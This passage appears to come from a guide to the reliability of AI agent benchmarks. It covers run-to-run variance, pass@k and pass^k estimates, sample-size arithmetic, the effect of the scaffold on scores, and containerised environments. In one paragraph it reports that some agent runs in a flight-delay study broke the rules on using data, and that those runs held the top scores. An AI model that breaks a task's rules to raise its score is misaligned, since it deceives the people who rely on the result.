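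### Does a fixed harness just repeat its own bugs?

If every team uses the same version of the same harness, they will all reproduce its mistakes. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a shared repository could spread errors across the research community. Inspect's changelog, for example, includes a fix for blank answer options that shifted the letters of a multiple-choice question. Two teams using the faulty version could have agreed on a wrong score, and their agreement would have made it look more reliable.

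Defenders of shared software can reply that once one person finds a bug, it can be fixed for everyone, and teams that saved their models' answers can rescore them. Private scripts have bugs too, and fewer people read them. This reply is convincing when the fault is in the scoring. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, for example, changing only the program that looked for the answer letter restored most of the lost accuracy.

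Saved answers are less useful when the fault affected what the model saw or wrote. The Open LLM Leaderboard's GSM8K test stopped generating some answers at a colon, so rescoring the saved text can't recover the rest. In such cases the team has to run the model again, which may be impossible if a provider has withdrawn it. Even with corrected scores, a developer who had used the faulty ones to choose training data would have to train another model to reverse that decision.

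Rerunning the same evaluation code also won't help anyone notice a bug in it. Users found the problem with LLaMA's MMLU scores because the leaderboard's results differed from those in the LLaMA paper, which Meta had computed with different code. A team can use one harness for its routine comparisons and still check for such differences by occasionally scoring a few checkpoints with an independent harness.

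## How much does an agent's score vary between identical runs?

An agent run twice on a large benchmark with the same settings usually gets totals within a few points of each other, but it solves a partly different set of tasks each time. When a model answers a single question, a changed token can affect only the rest of that answer. In an agent's run, a changed token can also change which command the agent runs, and the result of that command becomes part of its next input. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that four models fixing software bugs with the same scaffold averaged between 10.5 and 81.8 such steps. If two identical runs had a 1 percent chance of diverging at each step, 63 percent of pairs would diverge within 100 steps.

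### Where two runs diverge

Real runs diverge much sooner than that. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, February 2026) reports the results of running agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The full benchmark has 500 software problems, and automated tests check each fix.

The study covered three open-weight models. Qwen3-32B is a general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it that the Agentica project trained further for programming, and Devstral-2 is a programming model from Mistral with 123 billion parameters. Each model ran separately with R2E-Gym, the scaffold Agentica had used to train DeepSWE-preview, and with nano-agent, a minimal scaffold the researchers wrote. Each pairing of model and scaffold ran at the temperature the model's developers suggest and again at zero. These twelve configurations produced 60,000 trajectories, which are full records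 of an agent's messages, commands and results.

In pairs of DeepSWE-preview trajectories for the same task, run with nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5th at temperature 1.0 and 56th at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was 9th at temperature 0.6 and 32nd at zero. Temperature zero only delays the split, because rounding in the inference engine can still change a token.

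One task was to change Django, a framework for building websites, so that programs could loop over the pages of a long list. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning then diverged, with a plan to search for the relevant class in the first run and to check the source code in the second. The first run searched a single file and later inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests. One pair of runs can't show that the early difference in wording caused the failure, since the first run might still have succeeded if its later steps had gone differently.

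### The spread between runs

The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved over ten runs. The number after the ± sign is the standard deviation of a single run's score.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
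| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. For example, Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym at its suggested temperature scored from 21.4 to 26.4 percent, so a team that ran it only once could have reported either figure.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect this variation to grow as agents take on longer tasks. That may be true of individual tasks, but variation in the total score is limited because each task counts only as solved or unsolved, however far its trajectories diverge. If chance affects each task independently, the standard deviation of a score on 500 tasks can't exceed √(0.25 ÷ 500), or 2.2 percentage points. On a smaller benchmark of 50 tasks, the limit is 7.1 points. A fault that affects many tasks at once, such as an overloaded server, could push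 the variation above these limits.

### What temperature zero does

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairings. It was higher in four of them, though ten runs are too few to show that any of those increases is real.

Setting the temperature to zero lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4 to 20.4 percent with nano-agent and from 34.4 to 19.2 percent with R2E-Gym. Devstral-2's scores barely changed. Bjarnason and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems, but they did not test this. Another possible cause is that reasoning models can get stuck repeating themselves at temperature zero. However, Qwen3-32B, the model from which Agentica trained DeepSWE-preview, lost at most 1.6 points.

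With R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview beats Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points at the suggested temperatures but loses by 3.1 points, or about four standard errors, at temperature zero. A developer who chose temperature zero to make the test more repeatable would conclude that DeepSWE-preview's extra training had made the model worse.

*WatchPoint* (2026) tested website-building agents at temperature zero, with and without a simulated user who comments only after a first attempt fails. The user could not affect the first attempts, so they should have been identical in both conditions. But their results changed between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 percent) with one model and on 104 of 820 (12.7 percent) with another, GLM-5.

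Tasks gained and lost between identical runs mostly cancel out in the total score. *ReFold* (2026), a paper on shortening an agent's history to fit into the model's input, ran seven configurations twice on the same 50 tasks. In one pair of runs, the agent solved 37 tasks and then 39, failing three it had solved before and solving five it had failed. Six of the seven totals changed by one to three tasks. The seventh rose from 17 to 25, with five tasks lost and 13 gained. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 10 percent of the time.

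*Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, a 2026 study of agents on four scientific tasks, reports that 42 percent of configurations completed a task in some runs but not in others. Configurations with higher scores varied less.

### At least one success, or all of them

An average score does not show whether an agent solves the same third of the tasks in every run or a different third each time. Pass@k and pass^k, both averaged over tasks, distinguish these cases. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced a benchmark for customer-service agents, proposed pass^k for work where reliability matters. When k is 1, both measures equal the average score, pass@1.

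Suppose a team makes m attempts at each task and c of them succeed. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. The estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. The first formula subtracts the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures. The second is the share that contain only successes.

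Suppose an agent succeeds in four of ten attempts at a task. The ten attempts form 45 pairs. Both attempts succeed in six pairs, both fail in 15, and exactly one succeeds in the other 24. Pass@2, the share of pairs with at least one success, is therefore 30 ÷ 45, or 66.7 percent. Pass^2, the share in which both succeed, is 6 ÷ 45, or 13.3 percent.

| k | Pass@k | Pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
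| 2 | 66.7% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 97.6% | 0% |

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that calculating pass@k directly from the observed success rate gives estimates that are too low on average. In this example, that calculation puts pass@2 at 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent. It treats attempts as if they were drawn with replacement, so the same failure can count twice. For pass^k, the same method gives estimates that are too high.

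The agent could still succeed five times in a row, despite the zero in the last row. If its true success rate were 40 percent, it would do so about 1 percent of the time. The formula is right on average over many tasks but can give a crude estimate for a single task.

At temperature 1.0, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. In five attempts, the agent would on average solve 15.5 percent of tasks every time, fail 47.1 percent every time, and get mixed results on the other 37.4 percent. If every task had been equally difficult, pass@5 would have been 88 percent and pass^5 below 1 percent, so most of the stability comes from tasks clearly within or beyond the agent's ability. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was steadier, with a pass@1 of 63.5 percent, a pass@5 of 76.2 percent and a pass^5 of 49.1 percent.

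The gap can be even wider on hard tasks. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of business planning and optimization problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 11 of the 34 hardest tasks at least once in three runs, but only one in all three. The researchers picked one of those runs because it was close to their main results, so the three are not a fully random sample.

A high pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the successful attempt. The download page for Agentica's *DeepSWE Preview* leads with a score of 59.0 percent, which is for a system that generates 16 attempts and selects one. A single attempt averaged 42.2 percent in Agentica's tests, so readers who compare the 59.0 percent with another model's pass@1 will overestimate the difference between the models.

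### How many runs a two-point gain needs

Suppose a paper reports that a new scaffold raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified by two points, based on one run of each version. The median standard deviation across the twelve configurations was 1.5 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. Two equally good agents would differ by at least two points in about a third of such comparisons.

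To find a true difference Δ 80 percent of the time, while keeping false alarms at 5 percent, each agent needs n runs, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run and

n ≥ 2 × (2.8 × σ ÷ Δ)²

If σ is 1.5 points and Δ is two points, n is 8.8, which means running each agent nine times. This table gives the number of runs for other gains and for the smallest and largest standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

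| True gain | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Comparing two agents with nine runs each takes 9,000 task attempts. The study's 120 runs used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 213 million each, so this comparison would use about 3.8 billion. The 80 runs of Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview took about 3,500 GPU-hours on the researchers' own Nvidia A100 chips. At that rate, 18 runs would take almost 800 GPU-hours. Detecting a one-point gain would take four times as many GPU-hours.

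Few teams can afford to repeat runs for every decision. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that running every setting three times would have taken 96 runs and cost about $7,500. The researchers repeated only some settings, so 15 of the 24 results for the methods they tested come from single runs.

Even nine runs show only which agent does better on these 500 tasks, because repeating the tasks adds no new ones. Repetition also can't correct a difference in set-up. Agentica's 42.2 percent is an average of 16 runs with R2E-Gym at temperature 1, with up to 100 steps and an input limit of about 64,000 tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues used nominally the same settings and got 34.4 percent over ten runs. If single runs varied equally in both tests, the gap of 7.8 points is about 13 standard errors. Something other than chance must differ between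 the two tests.

### When each run produces something new

Comparisons of methods for improving agents need even more runs. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that repeatedly rewrite a model's prompts, stored notes or scaffold and keep the versions that score higher, without changing the model's weights. Each run of such a method produces a different agent, so luck affects both how good the agent is and how well it scores.

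One study separated scoring noise from differences in the agents' true quality by running the methods that produce agents 1,030 times in all and testing each resulting agent repeatedly. Scoring noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 3.7 points on three benchmarks and up to 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. The agents' true quality also varied between runs of the same method, with a standard deviation of up to 12.3 points.

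In nine papers on such methods, the proposed method beat its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points, but none of those results included a variance estimate. To detect a lead of that size, a team would need about five runs of each method on SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Zeng and colleagues calculate that comparing four methods with one run each would identify the best one 33 percent of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

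A team that cares about one task can't average over a benchmark. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They paired each agent with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. They scored each finished program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The six pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, while single runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. When they compared two agents on the same model using the average of three runs each, the weaker agent had the higher average 28 to 44 percent of the time.

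Keeping the best of three runs raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as the gap between the best and worst pairings. Before selecting the best runs, the researchers rejected the 10 of 312 that broke the rules on using data. Rejecting them hardly changed the median result, but they included the seven highest scores, so a team that kept the highest score without checking for violations could end up with a program that broke the rules.

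### Stopping when the estimate is good enough

Over five attempts, DeepSWE-preview would get the same result every time on about 63 percent of tasks, so many of the repeats add little information, and cutting them could save money. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a program that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in August 2026 to cut such repeats.

Optstop works with Inspect. As results arrive, it calculates a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true success rate, for each task and for a group of tasks, such as a benchmark. It combines the tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty. Sampling stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, by default five points for a group, or when more data has stopped narrowing it. Otherwise, the evaluation runs to its planned end.

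Stopping early is riskiest when an agent almost never succeeds, because the first success may come late. If the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it, so that it collects more data. Tasks should also run in random order, because an evaluation that starts with easy tasks could stop with too high a score.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings with about 200 items and ten repetitions each. The evaluations ran in full while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57 to 97 percent of the trials and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. Where answers were scored as either right or wrong, as in most agent benchmarks, the savings would have been 59 to 84 percent.

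None of the nine settings involved an agent. A team that can run only three attempts per task also has fewer repeats to cut, though AISI's *Optimal stopping* points out that skipping even a few long trials can save a lot. The intervals can also be too narrow. In one set of simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94 percent of the time did so about 80 percent of the time. The default width is too coarse for the two-point comparison above, because two agents whose scores are each uncertain by 2.5 points in either direction could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

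Inspect also lets users write their own stopping rules. AISI's *Early Stopping* suggests skipping the remaining attempts at a task after several consistent results. This can make an agent look more reliable than it is. An agent that solves a task 90 percent of the time will succeed in its first three attempts 73 percent of the time, and if the rule stops the evaluation there, the recorded success rate will be 100 percent. The formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume a number of attempts fixed in advance, so a team that wants to measure reliability should not use early results to decide when to stop.

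## How much of an agent's score comes from the software around the model?

Changing the scaffold can move an agent's score by less than one point or by more than 40, depending on the model and the benchmark. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher with nano-agent than with R2E-Gym, a gap far too large to be run-to-run noise. Qwen3-32B scored 7.5 points lower with nano-agent. Because a scaffold can help one model and hurt another, no fixed correction makes scores from two scaffolds comparable.

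### What a scaffold controls

At each step, the scaffold assembles the text the model will read, searches the reply for a request to use a tool, carries out the request and adds the result to the history.

The scaffold's prompt can conflict with the benchmark's. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a case on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. AssistantBench requires agents to return an empty answer if they can't find the information, but the scaffold's prompt required them to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models then explained why they were abstaining, and the explanation counted as a wrong answer.

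The scaffold also determines which tools the model has and what format it must use to call them. If the scaffold can't parse a call, the tool doesn't run, even if the call was sensible.

Some scaffolds handle errors for the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from a service deliberately made unreliable. Its original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. On one task, seven models submitted identical data, because the test was measuring the scaffold. When the models had to do the scaffold's work themselves, their scores covered the full scale from 0 to 1.

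On long tasks, the history eventually exceeds the model's context window, so the scaffold has to shorten it. Terminus-2, the standard scaffold for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, by default summarizes the history when fewer than 8,000 tokens remain. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Benchmarks as Software* that this sometimes left too little room for another turn, so they raised the threshold to 131,000 tokens for Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B. The models therefore ran in the same scaffold with different settings.

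Finally, the scaffold determines when an attempt ends, for instance after a set number of steps or when the model signals that it has finished.

### One bug in two scaffolds

The scaffold mini-swe-agent has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a command line. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used a version that stops any command after 30 seconds. Suppose a model using this version has to fix a bug in a program whose tests take 90 seconds. If it runs the tests in the ordinary way, the scaffold stops them before they finish. The model has to start them in the background and check the result later, run only some of them, or submit its fix untested.

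The other scaffold is OpenCode, which adds separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and has no such time limit. With OpenCode, the same model can run all the tests, see that one fails and correct its fix. This probably matters, because Dan and colleagues found that agents that ran tests after their last edit had about twice the odds of solving a task. That association may not be causal, since agents that are doing well may also be more likely to test.

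OpenCode has disadvantages of its own. A model that can't write tool requests in the expected format can do almost nothing in it, but might manage with mini-swe-agent's plain commands. OpenCode also gave agents a different version of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) from the one used for grading. In a few trials, the agent rebuilt part of the project with OpenCode's version and the grading program then crashed, so those trials counted as failures.

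### Large effects and small ones

Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up that benchmark.

Buchanan and colleagues found even larger differences on Terminal-Bench. They repaired 28 of its 89 tasks and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. They then compared OpenAI models in Terminus-2 and in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. With the standard time limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, and GPT 5.4 mini about 30 points lower. In a conference abstract of the same audit, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, the largest drop is 29.9 points.

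When the researchers extended the time limits by up to 32 times, the gap for GPT 5.4 closed and the gap for GPT 5.4 mini shrank to five points, or four to five tasks. They conclude that the models worked more slowly in Terminus-2 than in Codex but could solve nearly as many tasks. The gaps may have narrowed partly because both scores were approaching the maximum. Someone who needs an answer within the standard limit would still do better with Codex.

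Dan and colleagues found much smaller effects. They ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the 642 programming tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, with one counted attempt per task. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

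The scaffold accounted for 0.3 percent of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7 percent and the task for 32 percent. Most of the rest was variation between runs. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved nearly every task, which left little room for the scaffold to make a difference. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, was the most sensitive to the scaffold. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi.

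Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, reached the opposite conclusion from a similar design. They ran three models in three scaffolds, twice each, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks and did not shorten the history. The improved one added retries and shortened the history, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

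| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Switching from the minimal to the full scaffold raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold changed them by at most five points. By the researchers' measure, the choice of scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance in scores as the choice of model.

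The design largely explains that ratio, because the researchers deliberately chose models with similar scores on a public leaderboard and very different scaffolds. Chance may also account for most of the gaps between models. If these agents varied from run to run as much as the median agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, that variation alone would give each score in the table a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The measured standard deviation between models was only about 1.5 points. The order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds, but random scores would produce 4.5 reversals on average. The average improvement of ten points from the minimal to the full scaffold is too large to be due to chance.

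Neither study shows how much the scaffold matters in general, because that depends on how different the chosen models and scaffolds are.

### A difference that may be noise

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also tested three models on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, in each of the four scaffolds that come with it. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 26.7 points. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another.

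Each score came from one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so a difference of 26.7 points is four tasks. A score near 50 percent has a standard error of 13 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 18 points if they are treated as independent. The largest difference among the 18 possible comparisons is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. The researchers acknowledge that the noise of a single trial is about as large as the differences and that none of the differences is statistically significant.

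The scaffold explained 2.9 percent of the variance in these results, and the model explained 0.8 percent. The researchers suggest only that scaffolds mattered more than models here. Even that is doubtful, because with 180 results, chance alone could produce shares of about this size.

One of the four scaffolds may also have had an unfair advantage. Kapoor and colleagues found that the "few-shot" scaffold in τ-bench's official code included real test tasks among its worked examples. They discovered this after paying for a full set of runs and excluded the results. If the version that Zhang, Motaali and colleagues used still had the leak, agents in that scaffold could see solutions to some test tasks.

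### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Most comparisons of scaffolds cover a single benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to test combinations of models, scaffolds and benchmarks in one system. Their 2025 paper reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. They found that earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

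One leaderboard compared scaffolds designed for a single benchmark with a general scaffold that used the same prompts and tools everywhere. The specialized scaffolds scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 tasks, and in nine of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the computations in scientific papers. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite one large gap from the leaderboard, where GPT-5 scored 46 percent on SWE-bench Verified Mini with the specialized scaffold and 12 percent with the general one.

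On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI models did better with the SeeAct scaffold, so using either one as the standard would favour one company's models.

### Do model rankings survive a change of scaffold?

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used an expanded set of results from the leaderboard, with 29,923 runs, to estimate how much rankings depend on the scaffold. Their statistical model gives each attempt a probability of success and splits the variation in that probability (on a log-odds scale) into parts. Some parts belong to the model, the scaffold or the task alone. Others are interactions, such as a model doing unusually well in one scaffold. Four of the parts affect the ranking of models:

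- **M** is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds.
- **T** is the variance from models doing better on some tasks than others.
- **S** is the variance from models doing better in some scaffolds than others.
- **R** is the remaining variance, including chance.

A scaffold that helped every model equally would not change their order, so that effect does not appear in the list. If two scaffolds run the same models on the same n tasks, then

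inter-scaffold reliability = (M + T ÷ n) ÷ (M + T ÷ n + S + R ÷ n)

This is the expected correlation between the models' results in the two scaffolds. A value of 1 would mean that both scaffolds rank the models identically, and zero would mean that the ranking in one gives no information about the ranking in the other.

The estimates range from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, so model rankings are fairly likely to hold when the scaffold changes on CORE-Bench Hard but may change completely on Online Mind2Web. These values are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95 percent intervals are 0.00 to 0.58 for Online Mind2Web and 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, so the data provide very little evidence about how scaffolds affect rankings.

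A second measure shows why adding tasks often doesn't help. When k scaffolds each run the models on n tasks, the reliability of the resulting model ranking is

M ÷ (M + T ÷ n + S ÷ k + R ÷ (n × k))

Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain n, but S is divided only by the number of scaffolds. The next table uses the invented values M = 1, T = 2, S = 0.5 and R = 3.3.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Attempts per model | Reliability |
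|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.85 |

Running 50 tasks in four scaffolds ranks models more reliably than running any number of tasks in one scaffold. In the real data, adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

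Spreading tasks over different benchmarks can also help when ranking models on agent tasks in general. Hardy and colleagues project that dividing a fixed number of tasks among all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, because a model's advantage on any one benchmark would count for less.

The leaderboard is still reliable as a ranking of complete agents. For specific pairs of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on every benchmark. A buyer choosing between two finished agents can therefore rely on the ranking much more than a researcher comparing models can.

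### Models trained in one scaffold

Developers of open models often fine-tune them on trajectories from a single scaffold, most commonly OpenHands. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compares four fine-tuned models with the two original models they were built from, using SWE-bench Verified. Two of the four were trained on OpenHands trajectories, and the other two came from other training pipelines. The table lists each original model before its fine-tuned versions.

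| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (original) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 8.4 | 44.2 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 26.4 | 35.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 15.6 | 26.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (original) | 25.2 | 14.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

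SWE-Lego scored 44 points lower in OpenCode than in OpenHands, where its developers had collected its training data. OpenCode couldn't parse the model's tool requests, so most of its attempts contained no valid action. The model scored 37.6 percent in mini-swe-agent, so it could evidently still fix bugs.

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning causes the dependence on the scaffold, because the original models' scores vary by fewer points. This is less clear in relative terms, since Qwen3-32B, an original model, lost 72 percent of its score between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, more than any fine-tuned model. Differences in set-up may also account for part of the gaps, because the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores are published figures, while most of the other scores come from the researchers' own runs.

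Every fine-tuned model still beat its original in every scaffold, except for SWE-Lego in OpenCode. In Bjarnason and colleagues' results, DeepSWE-preview kept its whole gain over Qwen3-32B in a different scaffold. At the suggested temperatures, it led by 10.5 points in R2E-Gym, the scaffold it was trained in, and by 15 points in nano-agent.

Training in several scaffolds may make a model more adaptable. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares two versions of a Qwen3 model on the ClawEval benchmark. Training only in the ZeroClaw scaffold raised the model's score in Codex from 12.2 to 16.8 percent, while training in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex raised it to 32.5 percent. The second version had trained in Codex, so its score there doesn't show how it would do in an unfamiliar scaffold. Nex-N1's developers also trained it on trajectories in many formats, but it still did poorly in OpenCode and mini-swe-agent.

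The training method may also matter. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a 30B model fine-tuned on example trajectories produced valid submissions 17.7 percent of the time in one unfamiliar scaffold, while a version trained with reinforcement learning did so 83.9 percent of the time.

A developer who scores checkpoints only in the scaffold used for training can't tell how much of an improvement comes from the model getting better at programming and how much from it learning that scaffold's conventions. Testing some checkpoints in a scaffold the model wasn't trained in would help separate the two.

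### One standard scaffold or the best for each model?

Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-swe-agent usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the most capable systems can do. Adapting the scaffold to each model risks tuning it to the benchmark and makes the models harder to compare.

With a standard scaffold, differences in engineering effort between companies don't affect the comparison. If the scaffold is a small open program, it is also easier for outsiders to run than a closed-source commercial product. But a standard scaffold can put some models at a disadvantage. With Terminus-2 and the normal time limits, GPT 5.4 mini scores 30 points lower than it does in Codex, the scaffold its developer made for it.

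Using each model's best scaffold avoids that problem, but the scores then measure the model and scaffold together. Dan and colleagues ran most Claude and GPT models in their developers' scaffolds and open-weight models in mini-swe-agent, and labelled every result with the model, reasoning effort and scaffold. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4 percent in Claude Code and Kimi K3 scored 97.5 percent in mini-swe-agent. Because the scaffolds differed, we can't tell from these scores how much of the 1.9-point difference comes from the models. It is also hard to know which scaffold is best for a model, since another team might find a better one with more work.

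Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that comparisons between models on long tasks are invalid unless developers disclose the scaffold. They propose a "Harness Card" that would list the tools, prompt-building and retry rules, limits, checks and permissions behind each score. They accept comparisons that run every model in one disclosed scaffold. They also accept comparisons that vary both the model and the scaffold, with at least two of each, and report how much each contributes.

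Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that people read agent scores as rankings of models, even though each score reflects both a model and a scaffold. They accept that separating the two is artificial when someone is choosing a finished agent, because users always get both together. Their demand for disclosure is well supported, although their 7.8-fold ratio is not a good guide to the usual size of the effect. Disclosure tells readers that different scaffolds might explain a gap between two scores, but someone still has to run both models in the same scaffold, and preferably in more than one, to find out whether they do.

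## What must be held fixed in an agent's environment?

An agent evaluation is repeatable only if the agent runs under the same conditions each time. These include the files and programs on its machine, its memory and time limits, the websites it can reach and any other models it interacts with. A container preserves the files and programs, but the other conditions can change even when nobody edits the task.

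### How a containerised task works

Harbor, the framework that runs recent versions of Terminal-Bench, keeps each task in a folder. According to Harbor's *Overview*, the folder holds written instructions, a container definition, a settings file, a test script and a reference solution. The example settings in Harbor's *Task Structure* give the container one processor core and 2,048 megabytes of memory, allow two minutes for the agent and two for the tests, and leave internet access on.

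Suppose the task is to repair a program that misreads dates. One attempt has four steps:

1. Harbor starts a container from an image, which is a stored copy of the files and programs, or builds one from the recipe.
2. The agent reads the instructions and runs commands in the container until it stops or runs out of time. Harbor saves the trajectory.
3. Harbor runs the test script in the container as the agent left it. The script feeds the repaired program a few dates and checks the results.
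4. The script writes a number to a file, usually 1 for success or 0 for failure, and Harbor combines these numbers into the benchmark's score.

Harbor can also run the reference solution in place of an agent. If the tests reject it, something is wrong with the task.

| Part of the environment | What a container does about it |
|---|---|
| Files and installed programs | Preserves them, if every run uses the same image |
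| Memory and number of processor cores | Can limit them, but providers enforce limits differently |
| Processor speed | Depends on the machine |
| Packages the agent installs during the task | Come from the internet, often in the newest version |
| Websites and outside services | Has no control over them |
| Simulated users and judges | Has no control over them |

Even the grading can depend on the internet. Harbor's example test script downloads its testing program in each new container and doesn't specify a version, so a new release could change the result. If the download fails, the script writes 0, the same score it gives a wrong answer.

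### Memory limits and crashes

Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster and got scores that didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6 percent of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the mismatch to how the company's system enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processor figures.

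Software that runs containers uses two separate numbers, the amount it reserves for a container and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic's system set both to the recommended figure, so even a brief rise in memory use could end an attempt. The service behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed that figure temporarily.

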